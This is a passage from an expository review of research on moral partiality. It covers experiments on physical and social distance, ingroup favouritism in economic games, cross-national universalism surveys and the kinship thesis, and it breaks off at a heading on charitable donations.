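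More than thirty years after his original article, Singer (2004) wrote in *Outsiders* that as far as he knew nobody had disputed his claim that distance in itself makes no moral difference, although Kamm had published an article in 2000 on whether distance matters to the duty to rescue. Singer repeated that distance can affect how certain we are that our help will reach the right person, and that this can change what we ought to do.

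Kamm's two ponds still differ in one way besides distance, because she sees the children in the nearby pond and only knows about the others. People who judge the cases differently may be responding to the sight of a drowning child, which is close to Unger's point about conspicuous need. Unger and Kamm disagree about how much our reactions to near and far victims should count, but experiments are needed to find out whether people react to distance at all when everything else is equal.

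### Experiments that change only the distance

A clean test of physical distance needs two stories that differ in nothing else. For example, a woman learns by text message that a girl from her own country, whom she has never met, will die without an operation that only the woman can pay for. The money is certain to arrive. In one version the girl is in a hospital down the road, and in the other she is 8,000 kilometres away. If the distant girl were also a foreigner, or if the woman could visit only the nearby girl, researchers could not tell whether distance caused a difference in the answers.

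The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann reported five experiments in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013). They separated distance from the things that usually come with it, including how directly the helper learns of the victim's need, whether the two belong to the same group, and how effective the help would be. Distance then had no effect on how strongly people felt that the helper was obliged to act.

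A study can fail to find a difference because it was too small to detect one. Nagel and Waldmann therefore also used Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data support "no effect" over "some effect". This makes their result better evidence that there is no effect than an ordinary non-significant test would be, though it does not rule out a very small one.

They also compared two ways of asking. In joint evaluation, the same person judges both the near case and the far case. In separate evaluation, each person judges only one, and the researchers compare different people's answers. Someone who sees both hospitals side by side will notice that only the distance differs, and may decide on reflection that it shouldn't matter. Someone who sees only one hospital can't make this correction, so an unthinking bias toward nearby people should show up more clearly in separate evaluation.

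In *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments*, Nagel and Waldmann (2013) studied the question raised by Kamm's boat. They varied where the helper's means of helping were in relation to the victim, and used both ways of asking within one design. People's sense of obligation could be stronger when the means were close to the victim. This is expected if people care about whether help will work, since a boat beside the child can usually reach the child sooner. It gives little support to the view that distance matters for its own sake.

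Social distance seems to have a different effect from physical distance. *Biased Benevolence* (Kyle Fiore Law, Dylan Campbell and Brendan Gaesser, 2022) reports four studies in which people thought it less morally acceptable to help a socially distant person instead of someone closer, even though the help would do the distant person more good. In the first three studies the socially distant people might also have seemed physically far away, so the fourth matched everybody's physical distance. Participants still judged in favour of the socially closer person.

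Physical distance probably carries little or no moral weight of its own for most people. When someone feels less obliged to a refugee abroad than to a child drowning nearby, the more likely reasons are that the refugee is a foreigner, that her suffering is out of sight, that thousands of others could help, or that the money might never reach her. There is less evidence here than for social discounting, and it is limited in the same way, since the experiments use imaginary cases and come from rich countries. They also measure what people think they ought to do, and people who agree that a distant child has an equal claim to help may still help only the child they can see.

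## Favouring one's own group in cooperation experiments

Economists and psychologists use games to test how people treat insiders and outsiders. A participant decides how much to give a partner at their own expense, knowing little about the partner except their group. The group can be a nation, an ethnic group or a team that the researchers invented a few minutes earlier. Most of these experiments find that participants give more to their own group. But participants may also expect insiders to treat them better, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from caring more about insiders.

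### Three games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. For example, Farid might give his partner $3 out of $10 and keep the other $7. His partner can't reward or punish him, so in principle his choice depends only on how he weighs his partner's interests against his own.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players choose. Each earns more by keeping their money, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both give than if neither does. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, used a version in which each player starts with 10 units and can give any number of them to the other. The researchers double every unit that changes hands. The extreme choices have these payoffs:

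| | Partner gives 10 | Partner gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **You give 10** | You 20, partner 20 | You 0, partner 30 |
| **You give 0** | You 30, partner 0 | You 10, partner 10 |

Each unit you give costs you one and earns your partner two, whatever your partner does. When the stakes are small and the two of you are about equally well off, you should give everything if your altruism weight on your partner is above one half, and nothing if it is below. What you expect your partner to do matters only if you also want to repay generosity or hate losing out to someone selfish. Two people with the same altruism weights can then play differently because one expects more from their partner.

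The psychologist Henri Tajfel's minimal-group design strips a group of almost everything except its name. Researchers sort people by something trivial, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, or by a coin flip. Participants then divide points between two other people, whom they know only as, say, number 34 from Group A. They can't give any points to themselves, but at the end they receive whatever the others gave them. Suppose a participant has three options:

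| Option | Ingroup member gets | Outgroup member gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 13 | 11 |
| C | 11 | 17 |

*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) describes three strategies that participants tend to follow. Those who want the most points for everybody choose C, which gives 28 in total. Those who want the most for their own group choose B. Those who want their group to be as far ahead as possible choose A, although it gives the ingroup member four fewer points than B.

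### The size of the gap

In 2014 Balliet, Wu and De Dreu combined the results of 212 experiments on cooperation with insiders and outsiders. Overall, people cooperated more with insiders, with a Cohen's d of 0.32. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual decisions vary.

This means that a randomly chosen decision about an ingroup member would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen decision about an outgroup member about 59% of the time, if both kinds of decision follow normal distributions with the same spread. With no favouritism, it would be 50%.

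| Type of experiment | d | Chance that the ingroup decision is more cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.32 | 59% |
| No interdependence, such as dictator games | 0.19 | 55% |
| Interdependence, such as prisoner's dilemmas | 0.42 | 62% |

Interdependence means that each player's payoff depends on what the other does. According to *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism*, dictator games show no ingroup favouritism, but the pooled figure of 0.19 suggests that it is weak rather than absent.

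Ingroup favouritism can also be strong. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, sorted 1,850 people into groups by their answers to a colour-identification task. Each participant competed with an outgroup member for a bonus, which gave the groups more meaning than Tajfel's had. In 58 choices resembling small dictator games, participants could take the option that paid them most, or give up a little so that their partner gained more than they lost. Having an ingroup partner multiplied the odds of the generous choice by 4.57. At those odds, someone generous to one in five outgroup partners would be generous to slightly more than half of their ingroup partners. The competition probably accounts for some of this effect, and the screen displayed the partner's team next to the payoffs in every choice.

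### Compatriots and foreigners

Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017), in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, had more than 3,000 people play a trust game for real money. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to send to another, the researchers multiply it, and the other player decides how much to return. Each partner came from the participant's own country, another country, or a country the researchers didn't name. Participants trusted and cooperated with compatriots more than with foreigners. They also cooperated more with both groups when their reputation was at stake.

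The psychologist Carsten De Dreu doubted that this was evidence of parochialism. In *Giving decision-makers nondiagnostic person information promotes trust within and across nations*, he pointed out that participants trusted foreigners nearly as much as compatriots, and trusted both more than partners from an unnamed country. He suggested that people find it easier to trust somebody once they know anything about them, even just a nationality. This may well explain why participants trusted foreigners more than partners from an unnamed country, but it can't explain why they trusted compatriots more than foreigners, because they knew the nationality of both.

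The larger study used the prisoner's dilemma described above. Romano and colleagues recruited 18,411 people online in 42 nations, which together hold about 73% of the world's population. Each participant made 12 decisions, four with compatriots, four with foreigners and four with partners of unstated nationality. Participants gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and statistically significantly more in 39. The average effect size was d = 0.22, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela.

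Participants gave away 41.5% of their units on average. The d of 0.22 compares gifts to compatriots with gifts to foreigners and unidentified partners combined. If decisions varied as much as in the pilot study, where the standard deviation was 3.42 units, participants gave compatriots about 4.7 of their 10 units and everyone else about 3.9. By this rough conversion, they gave outsiders about five units for every six they gave compatriots.

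Most participants played for imaginary money. In Brazil, India and Poland, Romano and colleagues paid a randomly chosen part of the sample for real, and these participants favoured compatriots just as much. Online recruitment is a bigger limitation, because it probably missed most people like the Bangladeshi villagers in the rice experiment.

The size of the gap hardly depended on the country. The rule of law, the strength of kinship norms, religiosity and past exposure to infectious disease did not predict it. Earlier studies in less industrialized societies found larger differences between countries, though some of those studies asked people to allocate money between two others. People within a single country differed from one another about ten times as much as countries did. Countries differed more in how much their people gave to partners in general than in the size of the gap.

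People also distinguish between foreigners. In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study by Vanessa Clemens and colleagues, 6,182 people from 25 countries divided 150 "Talers", a made-up currency, between themselves and somebody from each of those countries. One of their decisions counted for real money. According to the University of Cologne's press release, *People like to share*, almost 90% of participants shared more with compatriots than with people from other countries. That figure includes anyone who gave compatriots even slightly more, so the average gap could be small. Participants also made decisions about partners from all 25 countries, which made it easy to treat them differently.

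Participants gave more to people from culturally similar countries and less to people from countries that had a past or present conflict with their own. People from wealthy nations gave more to those from poorer ones. Participants were most generous to Ghanaians and Kenyans and least generous to Americans and Chinese. Some must therefore have weighed need as well as nationality, which the prisoner's dilemma study did not measure.

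### Differences between people

The participants in the 42 nations also placed themselves on a scale from strongly conservative (0) to strongly liberal (10). In *Political ideology, cooperation and national parochialism across 42 nations*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) found that liberals gave slightly more to everyone and favoured compatriots slightly less. The correlation between liberalism and national favouritism was −0.02, so ideology accounted for far less than 1% of the differences between people in this favouritism. The correlation was statistically significant in only six countries.

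Liberals and conservatives differed more in how they described themselves than in how they behaved, but the correlation between liberalism and identifying with the world as a whole was still only 0.11. Ideology predicted behaviour better in richer countries with more effective governments, so research done only in the United States may exaggerate its importance elsewhere.

Some people might be more inclined than others to favour whatever group they are in. Researchers call people "groupy" if they discriminate against outsiders in every group context, even when the group is trivial and they gain nothing by it. *Ingroup favoritism is not time-stable* (2025), a working paper from Maastricht University, reports that neither ingroup favouritism nor groupiness was particularly stable among people studied over a year. Part of the instability may come from the measurement, since a few choices in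 a game can't measure anyone's preferences precisely. Even so, the result makes it risky to label a person partial or impartial after one session.

Even if individuals' favouritism towards their own group is unstable, the population average could be steady. Grimalda, Murtin and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Outbreak of COVID-19 and Individual Exposure to It Increase In-Group*, compared nationally representative samples of about 1,100 Americans each from 2017 and 2020. White, African American and Hispanic participants played trust games for real money with partners from all three groups. Out of $10, they sent members of their own group about 18 cents more than outsiders in 2017 and about 10 cents more in 2020, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Some theories predict that favouritism rises in an epidemic, because outsiders may carry disease or because fear of death makes people cling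 to their groups. The 2020 survey also followed the protests over George Floyd's murder, which may have separately affected trust between ethnic groups.

### Caring more or expecting more

Two theories dominate the debate over why people favour insiders. Social identity theory, which Tajfel and John Turner developed, holds that people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups, so they want their own group to do well compared with others. In Toshio Yamagishi's theory of bounded generalized reciprocity, a group is a network of mutual help, and people cooperate with insiders because they expect other insiders to help them in turn and could lose that help if they got a reputation for selfishness.

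Several results from the meta-analysis favour Yamagishi's theory. The gap was larger when payoffs depended on both players, which is when expectations can matter. It was also larger when both players knew each other's group than when only one did. Suppose Gita knows that her partner is Indian like her, but the partner doesn't know where Gita is from. The partner's ignorance should make no difference to Gita if she simply cares more about Indians, but it should if she expects special treatment from a fellow Indian, because her partner can't know that she qualifies. The gap was also larger when both players moved at the same time than when one could see the other's move first, which fits the idea that people use group membership to guess what a partner will do.

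People expect more from insiders. According to *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas*, the meta-analysis found that this difference in expectations was similar in size to the difference in cooperation. In that paper's own experiment, students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with ten people from their own city and university and ten from elsewhere, and their bias toward insiders developed as the game went on. Participants in the 42 nations also expected compatriots to give more than foreigners and strangers would, and these expectations partly explained why they gave compatriots more.

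But participants in that study stated their expectations after each decision. Someone who had just given a foreigner only two units might have predicted that the foreigner would give little, either to justify the choice or because people often assume others will behave as they do. In that case, the expectation couldn't have caused the decision.

Another result from the 42 nations fits poorly with Yamagishi's theory. If people favour insiders to protect their reputation, they should do so mainly in public. Romano and colleagues told participants that half of their decisions would appear on a public website. Participants gave more in public, but they favoured compatriots equally in both cases. The test was fairly weak, since the website listed participants under nicknames of two letters and two numbers, which would hardly help anybody build a reputation.

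The American trust games also suggest that expectations do not fully explain favouritism. Between 2017 and 2020, people who were not right-wing reduced their bias toward insiders when sending money, though their expectations about what they would get back changed little. Right-wing participants came to expect more back, but their bias in sending stayed the same. *Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism*, an analysis of 3,236 people in 17 societies, found that those who identified more strongly with their nation favoured their own group more when deciding whom to trust, as social identity theory predicts.

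Both explanations are probably partly right. The gap of 0.19 in dictator games suggests that people care slightly more about insiders, or feel they owe them more. Expectations of reciprocity may explain most of why the gap is larger, at 0.42, in interdependent games, although the two figures come from different sets of experiments that may differ in other ways. A gap in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore likely to exaggerate partiality. Participants who learned that foreigners were as cooperative as compatriots might give foreigners more without caring more about them.

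The dictator game doesn't settle the matter either, because people who are used to dealing with neighbours they will meet again may bring the same habits into a laboratory, even though they won't meet the other participants again. In the minimal-group design, participants know that others are also handing out points, so they may favour their group because they assume its other members are doing the same.

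### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

People may treat insiders better than outsiders because they are especially generous to insiders, especially harsh to outsiders, or both. To tell these apart, researchers need a comparison partner who belongs to neither group. The meta-analysis concluded that the gap comes from favouring insiders rather than treating outsiders badly. In the 42 nations, participants gave foreigners no less than they gave partners of unstated nationality.

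The prisoner's dilemma can't separate outgroup neglect from outgroup hate, however, because the worst a player can do is give nothing. Participants gave foreigners nearly four units out of ten, so on average they were evidently not indifferent to them, unless they gave only because they hoped for something back.

Abbink and Harris (2019), in *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, looked for hostility where it seemed more likely, between rival political movements in Thailand. Participants divided a large sum between themselves and three groups of about 20 people each: supporters of their own movement, supporters of its rival, and people who were politically neutral. They gave more to their own side than to the neutral group, and less to their rivals. When the groups were artificial, participants favoured their own but didn't penalize the others.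 Abbink and Harris conclude that favouritism and discrimination have different motives, and that discrimination is likely only when groups are in conflict. The lower gifts to people from hostile countries in the 25-nation study fit this conclusion.

### Parochial altruism and war

Hostility toward outsiders plays a much larger part in Choi and Bowles's 2007 model. It uses war to explain how natural selection could favour people who make sacrifices for their group, when selfish members benefit without making any. In the model, groups with more people willing to fight and die for them win more wars, take over more territory and leave more descendants.

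Suppose two bands have 100 members each, with 60 parochial altruists in one and 20 in the other, so parochial altruists make up 40% of everyone. The bands go to war, and the first loses six fighters, all parochial altruists, but wipes out the second. Parochial altruists are now 54 of the 94 survivors, or 57%, down from 60%. But if the survivors settle both territories and all have equally many children, 57% of the new population will have the trait, compared with 40% of the old one. In peacetime, the trait would slowly become rarer, because altruists would keep making sacrifices that benefit others. Frequent war can therefore sustain both the altruism and the hostility.

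In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) list laboratory experiments, ethnographic and archaeological reports, and simulations as support for this kind of theory. But they note that all this evidence comes from situations in which helping one's own group hurts another. It can't show whether people would be just as willing to help their group if nobody else suffered.

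They tested this with a game in which each participant belonged to one of two groups and could keep each euro, invest it in their own group or invest it in both groups together. In one version, investing in one's own group left the other group's money alone. In another, it took money from them. Each euro had these effects:

| Use of the euro | Investor | Each other ingroup member | Each outgroup member |
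|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | €1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Own group, harmless version | €0.50 | €0.50 | 0 |
| Own group, harmful version | €0.50 | €0.50 | −€0.25 |
| Both groups | €0.25 | €0.25 | €0.25 |

If people evolved to help their group in order to beat its rivals, they should invest more in their own group in the harmful version, because investing there puts it further ahead. Social identity theory predicts the same. Across three experiments, Aaldering and colleagues found no sign that participants wanted to widen the gap between the groups. But participants did prefer investing in their own group to investing in both, even in the third experiment, where investing in both created more money overall.

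Participants with a prosocial orientation, who generally put more value on what others get, invested in their own group only if this didn't hurt the other group. Individualists favoured their own group whether or not it hurt the other. The first experiment had only 101 students from the University of Amsterdam, about half of them prosocial, so its estimates for each type of person are imprecise.

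These experiments count against the idea that people help their own group mainly to beat another. They don't disprove Choi and Bowles's account of the past, since the students were playing for a few euros and were not at war, and the Thai experiment suggests that real conflict brings out more hostility. De Dreu and colleagues (2023) argue that distinct groups can form when people cooperate with those who return their help, and that identifying with a group is more likely a result of this cooperation than its cause. On this view, groups may coexist peacefully or integrate as well as come into conflict.

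### Whether generous people are less partial

*Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* reports that people with more cooperative preferences cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders in trust games, and its summary describes them as less parochial. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found the opposite in their 20 countries, where prosocial participants discriminated more than selfish ones, though the pattern reversed in some places.

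The design of the games may explain some of the disagreement. Participants in the 20-country study had to pay for every generous choice, so those who were generous to no one looked impartial. Böhm and colleagues, whose measure avoids this problem, found favouritism toward insiders more often among self-interested participants.

Prosocial participants in the Amsterdam experiments were not impartial. They would not take money from outsiders to help insiders, but they were much more willing to leave outsiders without a benefit they could have given them. In the version where investing in one's own group took nothing from outsiders, each outsider still missed out on the 25 cents they would have earned from a euro invested in both groups.

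## Universalism across countries and the role of kinship

Someone who gives more to a compatriot in a prisoner's dilemma may do so only because they expect more in return. The $1,000 question that Cappelen and colleagues asked roughly 64,000 people in the Global Universalism Survey avoids this problem, because neither recipient can repay the giver. The survey also covers many poorer countries, where researchers had little comparable evidence about partiality.

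### The survey and its checks

Gallup included the questions in its 2020 World Poll, using nationally representative samples from 60 countries with 85% of the world's population. Interviewers phoned respondents everywhere except India and Pakistan, where they visited them. They stated the sum in local currency, scaled to national income.

Each respondent answered three questions. In two, they chose a split between someone close and a stranger from the same country. Interviewers picked these two at random from a set of five, and domestic universalism is the average share the respondent gave the stranger. In the third, they chose a split between a compatriot and a foreigner, and foreign universalism is the share they gave the foreigner. Composite universalism is the average of the domestic and foreign scores. All three scores run from 0, where the closer person gets everything, to 100, where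 the more distant person does, and an even split scores 50.

Since the money was imaginary, the answers might not reflect what people actually do. Earlier research in the United States found that people who split imaginary money evenly also tended to do so with real money, and that they gave less to local organizations and more to national and international ones. For the other countries, the main check is another Gallup question, on whether the respondent had helped a stranger in the past month. Within countries, people who split the money evenly were about 6 percentage points more likely to report helping than people who gave the more distant person nothing. Countries with higher average universalism also tended to have a larger share of people who reported helping (a correlation of 0.36).

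The 6-point gap is modest, but helping a stranger also depends on how generous someone is overall and how often they meet a stranger in need. The check also relies on self-reports, so anyone who wanted to sound kind could have given the kind answer to both questions.

### Flipped answers

In 11% of the decisions, respondents gave the closer person less than half of the money. Cappelen and colleagues suspected that many of these respondents had misunderstood the question, or that interviewers had entered the amount for the wrong person. Among respondents who gave strangers up to half, those who gave more were also more likely to have helped a stranger, but above half, those who gave more were less likely to have done so. This would happen if interviewers had sometimes recorded $900 for a friend as $900 for the stranger. In their 2022 working paper, Cappelen and colleagues add that answers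 favoring the stranger were linked to low cognitive skills and clustered in particular parts of the sample.

They therefore flipped the answers of anyone who gave the more distant person at least half in every question, and more than half in at least half of the questions. The rule affected 4,328 people, or 6.8% of the sample. The most common pattern among them was to give everything to the more distant person every time, and the corrected data records these people as giving that person nothing.

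The correction works in only one direction. An interviewer who mixed up the friend and the stranger could also have recorded an answer favouring the stranger as one favouring the friend, but nobody flipped answers that favoured the friend. The rule would also misclassify anyone who sincerely wanted to give strangers more, perhaps because friends have other people to rely on. The question about helping strangers was used both to justify the correction and to validate the corrected scores, so the validation isn't fully independent.

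The correction can't have changed the overall results much, however. It altered 5.6% of the decisions, so it lowered the average share for the more distant person by at most about 5.6 percentage points. Cappelen and colleagues got almost identical results with a symmetric method, in which they dropped the suspicious respondents and an equal number whose answers were just as lopsided in the other direction. Using the original answers also made little difference, except to one result about democracy.

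### How people divided the money

Respondents gave the closer person about 63% of the money on average. Foreigners received an average of 37.5% across the 60 countries, which implies a relative weight of 0.6 if welfare is logarithmic.

Many people's answers were far from this average. Half of all decisions were even splits, and 15% gave the closer person everything. For the overall average to be 63%, the remaining decisions must have given the closer person about two-thirds on average, which implies a weight of about 0.5. Across all their answers, about 27% of respondents always split the money evenly, 60% gave the closer person more but not everything, and 6% always gave the closer person everything. The other 7% gave slightly more to the more distant person.

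Respondents favoured relatives, friends and neighbours more than people who merely shared their religion or ethnic background. Family ranked first in 55 of the 60 countries. Respondents also favoured compatriots over foreigners by a fairly large margin, even though a random compatriot is no more familiar to them than a random foreigner.

Average composite universalism ranged from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. With logarithmic welfare, these averages imply relative weights of about 0.35 and 0.85. Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America scored fairly high, and East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe scored lower. The ranking depends partly on who the outsider is. Western Europeans were particularly even-handed between compatriots and foreigners, while people in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were more even-handed when both recipients were compatriots.

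Country explained only 8.4% of the variation in composite universalism, so two people from the same country often differed more than the averages for China and Ethiopia did. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because three quick phone answers measure a person's attitudes imprecisely, and this error makes individuals look more different than they are.

### Whether people think their partiality is right

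People might favour their friends while believing that they shouldn't. To test this, interviewers asked a random half of the respondents how they would divide the money "if you were to do what you think is morally right". The average share for the closer person fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

The working paper explains this with a model, given here with simpler symbols. Let x be the share that a respondent gives the closer person and M the share they think morally right. Let d be how much more they care about the closer person than about the stranger, and c how much they dislike departing from their own moral view. They choose x to maximize:

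d·x − (c/2)(x − M)²

Each small increase in x is worth d to the respondent and adds c(x − M) to their discomfort. They stop when these are equal, which gives:

x = M + d/c

Suppose Hana thinks her friend ought to get 60%, but she is so fond of her friend that d/c is 0.05. She gives the friend 65%, but says 60% when asked what would be right. The difference between what people give and what they think is right therefore measures d/c, which averaged 0.006 in the survey. Respondents gave the closer person about 13.4 points more than an even split, and apparently thought about 12.8 of those points were right.

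So people endorse most of the partiality they show in the survey. The differences between groups also seem to come mainly from their moral views. Men gave the more distant person less than women did, and older people gave less than younger people. About 70% of each gap remained when respondents said what they thought was right.

But d/c can be small even when d is large, if c is also large. It is easy to do what one thinks right when the money and the friend are hypothetical. A mother choosing between her own sick child and somebody else's might depart much further from what she thinks fair. Respondents may also have read the ordinary version as asking what one ought to do, in which case both versions measured the same thing. The result is good evidence that people don't regard an even split as the ideal, but weaker evidence that they would live up to their ideals if the choice were real.

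### Rich countries, graduates and cities

In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan popularized the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) for the unusual societies that supply most psychology samples. Henrich later developed the idea into a theory of why Western people differ psychologically from others. Researchers in this tradition have often regarded rich countries as especially universalist, based on small samples and indirect measures.

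The survey does not support this. Richer countries were slightly less universalist (a correlation of −0.24 with the logarithm of income per person, p = 0.07). The correlation was −0.43 for choices between compatriots and −0.01 for choices between a compatriot and a foreigner. The high scores in sub-Saharan Africa explain only part of the pattern. Within countries, richer people were also slightly less universalist, though the differences were smaller than those for age and gender.

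Education is another case where Western results don't generalize. Cappelen and colleagues predicted before seeing the data that graduates and city dwellers would be more universalist, because earlier studies in rich countries had found this. Graduates were more universalist than non-graduates in the rich West, but tended to be less universalist in low- and middle-income countries. In rich countries outside the West, such as Japan and South Korea, the two groups did not clearly differ. City dwellers were more universalist in rich countries and less universalist in poorer ones. If education itself made people more universalist, graduates should be more universalist everywhere, unless only Western schooling has this effect.

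Universalists were also more likely to support reducing inequality, accepting immigrants and helping poor people abroad, mainly in rich Western countries. In the whole sample, moving from 0 to 50 on the universalism scale went with an increase of 0.06 to 0.17 points, on a four-point scale, in support for such policies. But most respondents at every level of universalism, including those who split the imaginary money evenly, agreed that the government should focus on poor people at home rather than abroad.

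### How kinship could shape universalism

If wealth doesn't make countries universalist, their family structures might. Benjamin Enke, a Harvard economist who later worked on the survey, argued in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019) that societies with large, close-knit extended families need a different morality from societies without them.

Suppose Ivo can rely on 300 members of his clan to lend him money, help with the harvest and defend his land. They can shame or punish him if he cheats. He has little to gain from dealing with strangers, so his parents have little reason to teach him to treat strangers fairly. Jana has only 12 relatives, so she often needs help from people outside her family. She can get it only if enough people in her society deal honestly with strangers. Her parents and their neighbours therefore have more reason to teach their children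 a morality that applies to everyone.

In Enke's model, parents can invest in teaching such values, which he interprets as raising a child to believe in a god who punishes wrongdoing. Societies with loose kinship ties start investing earlier and become more universalist. Later, technology raises the gains from trading and working with strangers, as the Industrial Revolution did, and the loose-kinship societies benefit most. Societies with tight kinship ties then begin investing too, but they remain less universalist and end up poorer.

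To measure kinship, Enke used the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a collection of data on more than 1,200 ethnic groups as they lived before industrialization. He gave each group a point for each of these features:

- people live in extended families
- married couples move in with the husband's or the wife's group
- people trace their descent through only one parent's line
- clans live together in their own part of a settlement

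The kinship tightness index is the average of these points, so it runs from 0 to 1. Speakers of Min Chinese had at least the first three features, so they score 0.75 or more. Enke then assigned scores to present-day countries according to the ancestry and languages of their populations.

His main evidence about partiality today comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people how much they trust various groups. He subtracted trust in strangers, foreigners and people of another religion from trust in family, neighbours and acquaintances. Across countries, moving from 0 to 1 on the kinship index was associated with a gap more than one standard deviation larger. Among people from different ethnic groups in the same country, the gap was 0.17 to 0.40 standard deviations larger. People whose ancestors had tight kinship ties trusted their families and neighbours more and everybody else less.

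Enke's account also complicates the idea that the moral circle began with kin and tribe and has widened ever since. According to the anthropological studies he cites, hunter-gatherers live mostly with people they aren't related to and have fairly weak extended families. Kinship probably tightened when people took up farming and herding, because they needed many people to harvest crops and defend land. He also found tighter kinship where malaria and sleeping sickness could spread easily, perhaps because disease made travel dangerous.

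Jonathan Schulz, Henrich and colleagues (2019) argue that the Western Church helped to dissolve extended families in Western Europe, and that this made people there more universalist. Researchers in this field use cousin marriage as a sign of tight kinship today, because marrying a cousin keeps both spouses' loyalties within one family.

### Testing the kinship thesis

Cappelen and colleagues compared average universalism in each country with several characteristics that these theories emphasize. The correlations below appear first in raw form, then adjusted for income per person.

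| Characteristic of the country | Raw correlation | Accounting for income |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship tightness of its people's ancestors | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Cousin marriage today (logarithm) | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ancestors' reliance on irrigation | −0.33 | −0.38 |

All of these point in the predicted direction. The theory about irrigation is similar to the one about kinship. Large irrigation systems, such as those for rice paddies, require neighbours to cooperate closely, and this may have taught people to put their own group first.

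The raw correlation between universalism and kinship tightness is too weak to distinguish from zero (p = 0.17), so the case for Enke's index depends on controlling for income. Doing so may be reasonable, because countries with looser kinship tend to be richer and richer countries tend to be slightly less universalist, so the raw correlation could understate the link. But on Enke's account, kinship helped determine how rich countries became, which makes income a doubtful control. A country with tight kinship that is as rich as Norway must have become rich for some other reason. If that reason also made its people more partial, we would wrongly attribute their partiality to kinship.

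The negative link between income and universalism is also a problem for the theory. In Enke's model, universal values help make societies rich, so today's rich countries should be more universalist. His evidence about trust does fit the survey, since countries whose people were more universalist also had a smaller gap between trust in insiders and trust in outsiders (a correlation of −0.41, or −0.64 after accounting for income). But trust is a belief about how others will behave, and people who live where courts are weak may have good reason to distrust strangers they still care about.

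The link between Christianity and universalism is weak evidence about the Church's effect on families. The thesis is about centuries of influence by the Western Church, and a country's share of Christians today is a poor measure of that. Ethiopia, the most universalist country in the survey, has an ancient Orthodox church, and Christianity spread through much of the rest of sub-Saharan Africa only in the last two centuries. In the working paper, religious Christians were also more universalist than less religious ones, while the opposite was true of Muslims, Jews, Hindus and Buddhists. Christian teaching or churchgoing might therefore affect universalism apart from any effect on kinship.

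Sixty countries also provide less evidence than sixty independent cases would, because neighbouring societies share customs, religions and ways of farming. In the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a group's kinship score correlated at 0.66 with its neighbours' average. The survey makes it plausible that kinship affects how people weigh strangers, but we can't use it to separate the effect of kinship from the effects of everything that spread along with it.

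### Democracy

People who choose their leaders together may come to see each other as equals, whatever group they belong to. More democratic countries were more universalist (0.22, or 0.42 after accounting for income). But countries differ in many other ways, so Cappelen and colleagues also compared people within the same country.

Spaniards in their twenties have lived only under democracy, while those in their seventies grew up under Franco. In Venezuela, older people have spent more of their lives in a democracy than younger people have. If democracy fosters universalism, the gap in universalism between young and old should favor the young more in Spain than in Venezuela. In comparisons of this kind covering more than 50,000 respondents, each extra point in a person's lifetime average on a ten-point democracy index went with a share for the more distant person that was 0.38 percentage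 points larger. A lifetime in a full democracy instead of a full autocracy would then add almost 4 percentage points to that share.

The second comparison used 2,741 migrants and compared people who now live in the same country but came from more or less democratic ones. Migrants from more democratic countries were more even-handed between people close to them and strangers in their new country, but not clearly more even-handed between compatriots and foreigners. The comparison by age also gave a larger estimate for domestic universalism than for foreign universalism, though that difference could be due to chance. Living in a democracy may lead people to treat their fellow citizens more equally without making them care much more about people abroad.

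This evidence is tentative. The effect in the comparison by age is statistically significant only when the suspicious answers are flipped, and a few extreme answers have a large influence in the original data. People who leave a dictatorship may also differ from those who stay.

### The same countries in games

The cooperation experiment in 42 nations found favouritism toward compatriots almost everywhere, and the strength of kinship norms did not predict its size. In both the experiment and the survey, people within a country differed from one another by about ten times as much as countries did, although the survey seems to show much more variation between countries than the experiment does. Even in Ethiopia, the average survey respondent gave the more distant person less than half.

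The studies may disagree about kinship because they compare different groups. The game compared how people treat compatriots and foreigners, whereas Enke's theory is mostly about how people treat relatives and neighbours compared with everyone else. Across countries, even-handedness in the survey's domestic questions correlated only moderately with even-handedness in its foreign question (0.48). The game's participants also came from online panels, which probably include too many graduates and city dwellers. These groups are more universalist than their compatriots in the rich West but less universalist than them in poorer countries.

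Participants in the game gave outsiders roughly five units for every six they gave compatriots, which looks much less partial than the survey respondents' split of $375 for a foreigner and $625 for a compatriot. But participants in the game could give more to both by keeping less for themselves, whereas survey respondents could give the foreigner more only by giving the compatriot less.

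## Where charitable donations and disaster relief go

When Cappelen and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a compatriot and a foreigner, the foreigner got about $375. A much smaller share of actual charitable donations leaves the country. Economists call the tendency to give within one's own community or country "home bias." It is harder to explain than to measure, because donors can give only to charities they have heard of and rarely see what becomes of their money.

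### National figures

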